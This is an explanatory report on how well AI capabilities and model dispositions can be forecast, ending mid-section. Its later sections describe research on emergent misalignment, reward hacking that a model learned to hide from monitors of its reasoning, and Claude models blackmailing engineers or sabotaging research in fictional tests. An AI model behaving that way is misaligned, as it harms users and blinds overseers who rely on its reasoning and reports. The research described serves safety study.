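### Has reliability improved?

Forecasts of ARC-Challenge scores missed by about 11 points in 2024 (Bhagia and colleagues), 0.7 in 2025 (Krajewski and colleagues) and 1.4 in 2026 (Hu and colleagues). But the later forecasts were easier. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the score of a model that used about 75 times as much computing power as their whole ladder of smaller models. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7, and Hu and colleagues already had data from a fifth of the run. The clearest evidence that methods have improved is Hu and colleagues' comparison of their method with the S-shaped curve on the same runs, but their method works only once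 training has started.

Developers who keep the same training recipe can expect their predictions to be off by a few points on many multiple-choice tests, and occasionally by ten, when the planned model uses 30 to 75 times as much computing power as all the small models used for the prediction combined. Predictions of an average over several tests are more reliable than predictions of any single score. The evidence for programming and mathematics comes from selected problems or much shorter extrapolations. None of these studies predicted, before pretraining began, how well a post-trained model would do on difficult reasoning problems or long tasks with tools, which are now among the abilities that companies most want to predict.

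## How well have people forecast when capabilities would arrive?

A developer planning a training run knows its size and recipe, but someone forecasting what the best AI system will be able to do by a given date has to guess which models companies will release, how much they will spend and which techniques they will invent. People have registered many such forecasts since 2021. Their predictions of benchmark scores were very poor at first but fairly good by 2025. Then in 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, years earlier than most forecasters had thought likely.

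### The contest of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score that any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%.

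The forecasters also expected 57.1% on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, and the best system reached about 68%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they had forecast. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which tests whether a system can classify images altered to fool it.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3% result, for its Minerva model, on the forecast's target date. If Google had waited until July, the best score on that date would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. When a single new model can raise the record by 43 points, the accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date depends heavily on when one company publishes its results.

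A good forecaster gives such jumps a reasonable probability, but the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. This may be partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be. However, Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 with no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

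Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and checked them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected to raise scores. Most of those he listed for MATH happened, though he had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more text. Two questions are too few to establish any forecaster's skill.

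### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in a field such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments.

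By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
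| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance. But the same advance in language models led to all four, so the forecasting misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. On the olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was about 0.84 and the superforecasters' was about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

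Both groups overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the superforecasters by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60.

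Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat a no-change baseline or a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change baseline but not the trend rule.

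These simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores changed faster, and a no-change forecast for MATH would have been useless. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the more accurate participants did not hold distinctive views about risks to humanity by 2100, so a good short-term record gave almost no help in deciding whose long-term warnings to believe.

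### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey received 421 usable responses between 30 November and 20 January. Epoch AI later analysed the results. The starting scores in the table include scores from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

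| Benchmark | Subject | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

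On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average, while a no-change forecast would have been off by about 30. This was a real success, but some of the figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. The seven-point error on SWE-Bench Verified was large relative to the actual gain, since forecasters expected models to improve on o3's score by 16 points and they improved by only nine. On FrontierMath, the overall forecast was nearly perfect because it combined errors in opposite directions. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

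Scores on the same benchmark were also not always comparable. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. OpenAI measured the 24% starting score on FrontierMath in its own tests, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, had measured at most 18.7% for the same model.

The respondents judged their own uncertainty better than the forecasters of 2021 had. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and 81% of these ranges did contain it, averaged over the five benchmarks.

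They did worse on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges included that figure. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

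The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in three areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about forecasting skill, and respondents also had to guess what OpenAI would decide and disclose.

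### A scenario that its authors graded

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed ten months away would take about 15 months.

The 65% depends on how the group weighted its predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on pace, so the group averaged within each category and then combined the category averages. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

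The errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached the predicted $500 billion four months late. The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice. However, a sympathetic grader can easily judge a description like that to be correct.

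Two members of the project, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th out of 413 in the AI Digest survey, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected. Vollmer did worst on SWE-Bench Verified and Larsen on RE-Bench, in both cases because they overestimated progress.

The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It attached no probabilities to them, so nobody can tell whether the 48% success rate reflects poor judgement or bold predictions.

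### Extending a trend

Forecasters often start by fitting a line to past results and extending it. A popular data series for this comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured in the hours a human expert would need. Models have longer horizons at 50% success than at 80%, so forecasters have to specify the success rate.

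If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H₀ × 2^(t/d).

*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a CBMM talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted that by early 2027 models would succeed half the time at tasks that amount to a full day's work. The prediction extended a trend in which the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months.

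In April 2026, when the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The survey ran until 11 May, and the median expert expected the best horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A seven-month doubling time gives the same figure, since 20 April to 31 December is about 8.4 months and 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) is 3.4. But the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase predicted for the year had happened in under three weeks.

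Part of the problem is that the record jumps each time METR tests a better model, while the fitted curve is smooth. The choice of doubling time matters more. With a doubling every four months, the forecast for December would have been 6.4 hours. The panel also departed from the trend in its longer-range forecasts. A seven-month doubling time would take the horizon from 1.5 hours to eight hours by about September 2027, but the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Those forecasts relied on judgement, and they may prove right because the trend may not last.

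The Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, can be forecast with a straight line. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which *The Epoch Brief* described as above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, so the new model added about four months of progress at the usual rate. But Epoch AI had earlier scored GPT-6 Astra at 166. Because a model's score can change by three points, or more than two months of progress, a single result above the trend is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

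The index is also an average, so it leaves out a lot of detail. Someone who had predicted its exact value for November 2026 would still not have known that AI was about to transform mathematics.

### Mathematics in 2026

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems to solve in a week. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

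OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the 372 were complete solutions and that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT's most expensive plan. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, was stunned that the model had used one of his own favourite techniques on two unrelated problems.

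On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

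In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median expert gave a 20.4% chance of this happening by 2030 and the median superforecaster 20.5%. The superforecaster in the title, Dan Mayland, gave 40%. He put a lot of weight on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be a year and a half away.

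Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. No proof from late 2026 can therefore qualify by the end of 2027. His forecast will score almost perfectly, even though AI solved such a problem a year before the deadline. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is similarly strict. A solution counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. In June 2026 the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

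Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, did better. In January 2026 she named a harder and an easier achievement in each of five areas, and gave the harder ones a 20% chance of happening that year and the easier ones 80%. One of the harder ones was AI writing a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She graded her forecasts that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and thought AI had achieved this in spirit, though perhaps not the writing. AI had also solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, which she had given an 80% chance.

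Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten things would happen by the end of the year. By mid-August, two clearly had and two more arguably had. That is a reasonable record, although she judged milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she expected. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding, but its progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations.

Mathematics was so hard to forecast partly because an open problem is either solved or unsolved. Until 2026, forecasters had almost no trend to extend in the number of famous problems solved by AI, just as small models' near-zero scores give no warning of an emergent ability. Models had been improving rapidly on FrontierMath and at the olympiad, but those problems have known solutions, and nobody knew how much harder open problems would be for a machine. The difficulty turned out to vary enormously between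 problems. OpenAI's model astonished mathematicians even though it made progress on only about 9% of the open problems it tried.

### What one surprise implies about the next

These results led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect faster progress. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

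He argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI excels at, which is working through a long list of conjectures. Mathematicians also want theories that deepen their understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want to know which changes make training cheaper or models better, and they can find out by trying many ideas. A system that is persistent and can combine ideas from different fields might therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

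Patel grants that AI has progressed most where a computer can check the answer, and gives counterexamples as an example. That example is weak, because Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of OpenAI's results as counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share among AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the human share over the past decade. The wider objection about checkable answers is stronger, because a computer can check a proof easily and conclusively, while an experiment in AI research can be expensive and ambiguous. The models that Epoch AI tried on its own work were also weakest at tasks that required judgement.

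Others changed their minds less after the same events. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Cotra also doubted that she should raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes just because easier milestones had come early. She had chosen those milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

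### Better forecasters or easier questions?

The forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate than those for 2022, though both were made about a year ahead. Progress was rapid, and the 2025 survey may have attracted people who expected that, but this alone doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and their forecasts of benchmark results were no more accurate than those of respondents who expected it later.

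The questions had also become easier to forecast. In 2021 forecasters had only a few low results on MATH to go on. By the end of 2024 they had seen successive models go from low scores to high ones on similar tests, and many were still making their forecasts when o3's results came out. Some scores were also so close to 100% that forecasters could not underestimate them by much.

Forecasters also seem to have learned to leave room for large jumps. Steinhardt got good results in 2023 after studying what had gone wrong in 2022, and the 2025 respondents gave ranges wide enough to include most of the outcomes. But nobody has shown that forecasters can do better than simply extending the trend. The tournament's participants couldn't, and the panel's forecast for METR's horizons was almost exactly what the trend gave.

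Forecasts can also be wrong when there is a clear trend to extend. Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half because its growth sped up. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. It closed on 25 January, before any of the year's major mathematical results, so respondents could not take those results into account.

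## Can a model's dispositions be predicted from its training?

Developers can roughly predict a model's dispositions from its training, but only in limited settings. The best published method uses a set of training examples to estimate whether a particular bad behaviour will become more common. It does clearly better than chance, but it doesn't predict how common the behaviour will be, and its developers have tested it on only one kind of post-training. Developers can also estimate how often a behaviour occurs by sampling a finished model, but by then they have paid for the training and may have created a model they didn't want.

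### Why the training data leave so much open

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it can change how a model acts in almost every conversation. Chinchilla's pretraining used 1.4 trillion tokens. In an Anthropic experiment described below, training on 3 million tokens of conversation cut one serious kind of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Since so little text can have such a large effect, seemingly minor details of the text may matter a great deal.

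The same training data can also produce different dispositions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Suppose the developers of Wren, the imaginary model, train it on 1,000 conversations in which a polite user gets a sum wrong and the assistant corrects it. Wren might learn to put accuracy ahead of pleasing people, or only to correct arithmetic, or only to correct people who are polite. Its replies to the training conversations would be the same in each case, so its loss on them couldn't show which it had learned. The difference would appear only later, perhaps when an angry user asked it to praise a bad business plan.

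In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how an AI model should behave. They then gave both the same alignment training, which is post-training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models ended up with different values, which no one could have predicted from the alignment data alone.

Forecasters also lack a measure of dispositions comparable to training loss. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Emergent Mirage* that alignment has no smooth, calibrated metric. Researchers usually ask a model some questions, have another model grade the answers, and count the answers that score below a cut-off. The result depends on the questions, the grader and the cut-off. Different teams choose these differently, so they can't easily combine their results into a trend.

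### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow flaw can change its behaviour broadly. They took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on examples of insecure computer code. The new model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" does not refer here to a change that comes with scale, though it does when applied to capabilities.

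Other teams have since caused the effect with bad medical advice, examples of cheating on harmless tasks, and even data in which each example looks innocent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers people had posted to chemistry questions online. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Someone who read the upvoted answers beforehand would have had little reason to expect that.

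Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. Another is that the model responds to the intent or context that the examples imply. A third is that properties of the training process are responsible. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each theory comes from different models, data and training methods, so it can't show which theory is right.

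The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but about 6% on a broader set chosen in advance. Many later studies used fewer than ten questions. Their graders can also mistake a model that has become less competent for one that has become malicious.

Domingues and colleagues built a more careful test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 harmful datasets, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. These control models showed almost no increase in misalignment, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment in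 the other models. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so a developer who correctly forecast the overall rate still wouldn't know which kinds of misbehaviour to expect, such as lies or insults.

The researchers fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

### How brittle is the effect?

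Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found that superficial features of the data could change the results. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the safe advice seemed to work well, because the model's answers improved sharply after only 40 examples and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

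The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Someone who judged the training data only by the quality of the advice would have missed the effect of length. These experiments used one model and mostly one subject, so they don't show how often answer length has this effect.

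Rao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the model. Earlier work had found that the direction in which training changed a model's parameters turned abruptly at about the time the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first phase of training but not in the later ones, and it did not consistently accompany bad behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in most of their experiments, the better a model learned a narrow dataset of bad advice, as measured by its training loss, the more misaligned it became on other subjects. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that learned the bad advice equally well but behaved much better on other subjects. Loss may therefore help predict how misaligned a model will become once a developer knows that a dataset is harmful. It can't identify harmful datasets, because a model can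 also reach a low loss on good advice.

Before the narrow fine-tuning, they also recorded the model's activations on each test question, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. From these, they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how badly the model would answer after fine-tuning. However, they had to fit this relationship to scores from models that they had already fine-tuned.

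### Forecasting from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of over 5,000 questions about how training changes a model's behaviour. For each question, the forecaster is given a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or flattery, and estimates the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

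Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one kind of bad behaviour in one subject, such as flattery in business advice. The researchers kept only examples that an AI safety monitor did not flag. Six datasets contain correct answers to ordinary questions. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, and most of these 16 have bad examples added in varying amounts.

To measure the actual changes in behaviour, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, both before and after training. Each question had one bad option, and the model answered it 20 times. They counted an increase in bad answers only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless training data caused in the same model.

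The final test had 426 questions about the five most capable models, using datasets that had not been used to develop the forecasting method. The failure became more common in 95 of these cases (22%), so a forecaster could be right 78% of the time by always answering "no".

For this reason, Chen and colleagues also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. If we pick at random one case in which the failure became more common and one in which it did not, the AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first case the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

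| Forecasting method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each model forecasts its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the frontier models asked directly | 0.653 |
| An open model trained on the benchmark | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four extra signals | 0.785 |
| The same four signals, combined by a fitted formula | 0.801 |

When the researchers asked frontier models directly, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a version of the test balanced so that half the answers were "yes", GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5 51.0% and the formula 69.7%.

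### The four signals

The successful method divides the judgement into parts, all of which are available before the developer trains the model on the new data:

- *Base rate.* How often has this failure mode become more common in earlier training runs with other models and datasets?
- *Push towards this failure.* An AI auditor searches the dataset and writes a report on any bad patterns. A second AI system reads the report and rates how coherently the data push a model towards the failure in question.
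- *Push towards misbehaviour in general.* This is the highest of those ratings across all the failure modes.
- *Prior tendency.* How often does the model already pick the bad option?

Chen and colleagues combine these with a logistic regression, which gives each signal a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b).

α, γ, B and b are the signals, in the order above, and σ is the standard sigmoid function. The weights come from 2,336 questions about weaker models.

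The formula relies most on B, the general push towards misbehaviour. Across datasets, B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that became more common, which fits the research on emergent misalignment. If the developers of Wren train it on flattering business advice, a forecaster should worry about other kinds of misbehaviour as well as flattery. The model's prior tendency predicted poorly on its own, with an AUROC of 0.410. A separate analysis found that the choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model did.

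GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when given the same signals, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. Since 22% of the cases turned out badly, a forecast that gave every case a 22% chance of doing so would score 0.173. The formula's improvement over that forecast was modest, at about 23%.

### What the multiple-choice tests miss

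A model that picks the sensible option from a list may still flatter a user in a long conversation. Chen and colleagues describe their multiple-choice questions as a proxy for open-ended behaviour, and one of their experiments shows why the difference matters. They used the forecasts to help remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, one of the two real collections, and trained four models on what was left. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased less in all four than it did with training on the full data.

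They then tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. Training on the filtered data raised the misbehaviour score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the full data. The error bars overlapped, so it is unclear whether filtering helped in this setting, which more closely resembles real use.

The 426 test questions also provide less evidence than 426 independent questions would, because they come from only 27 training runs on nine datasets, six of which are versions of UltraChat. The published margin of error was calculated as if the questions were independent, so it is probably too narrow. But the AUROC stayed near 0.80 when the researchers chose the test models and datasets at random.

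All the training runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on about 1,000 examples each. The method has not been tested on reinforcement learning or on the much larger data mixtures that companies use. The test models, which include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, are well behind the best current models.

### Does good behaviour spread as well?

Companies trying to make a model behave well have the opposite problem, because they can't train it on every situation and need good behaviour to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional tests.

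The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its values reduced it far more, as did conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, even though these conversations were much less like the tests.

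| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also discusses its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

This result surprised Anthropic's researchers, and a forecaster would also have got it wrong by assuming that the data most like the tests would help most. The quality of the answers mattered more than their topic. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

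Training on situations like the tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Training on the advice data led to better results on both the original tests and a broader automated assessment.

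Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. A similar method worked less well at OpenAI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI systems. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and nobody has shown which of these explains the different results.

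In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on insecure code, by contrast, can have broad effects, and developers have no established rule for predicting whether the effects of training will be broad or narrow.

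### A penalty that hid cheating

Google found that training changed what one model disclosed more than what it did. The company was studying reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

According to results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The drop in those words alone might have looked like success. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair measure of all hacking, the number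 of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation, though the evidence comes from small runs, not a released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

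The direction of the change was foreseeable, because OpenAI researchers had reported in 2025 that penalising a model for thinking about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions. But a developer who tracked only the model's words would have thought that hacking was declining, and a forecast based on that trend would have got even the direction wrong.

### Behaviour that followed a curve

Some effects of post-training are much more regular. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when developers rely too heavily on a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. At first, choosing higher-scoring answers gives better answers. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising but the answers get worse, because the high scores are increasingly due to the reward model's mistakes.

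To measure this cheaply, they used a large reward model as the "true" judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a small reward model liked best, the true score followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. When d is 3, which takes about 22,000 answers, it has fallen to 0.75. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve.

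The constants changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, much as loss does with scale. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found that curves of the same kind fitted methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. These laws of behaviour describe only the overall quality of answers. A developer can use them to predict that too much optimisation will do harm, but not whether the model will become more flattering, more long-winded or more deceptive.

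Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a particular trait more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo's researchers tested the framework on several training set-ups and hope it will replace some of the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, comes closest to giving forecasters a signal they can measure before training. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. They used the difference between its average activations in the two cases as a direction that represents the trait. They then measured how much further the answers in a new dataset lay along that direction than the answers the model would have given itself. This gap helped predict how much the trait would increase after training,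 and it picked out some harmful examples that an AI filter had missed.

The experiments mainly covered three traits (malice, flattery and making things up) in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method works only for traits someone has thought to look for, and it requires access to the model's activations. Chen and colleagues could not use such methods on the proprietary models in their benchmark, which is one reason they relied on reading the data.

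## Can behaviour in use be predicted before release?

Developers can predict fairly well how often a finished model will repeat the common kinds of misbehaviour seen in earlier models, as long as people use it in much the same way. But some individual forecasts have been badly wrong, and tests before release have missed problems that nobody was measuring. Developers can run a finished model to see what it does, but they still have to guess what situations users will put it in.

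### Replaying old conversations

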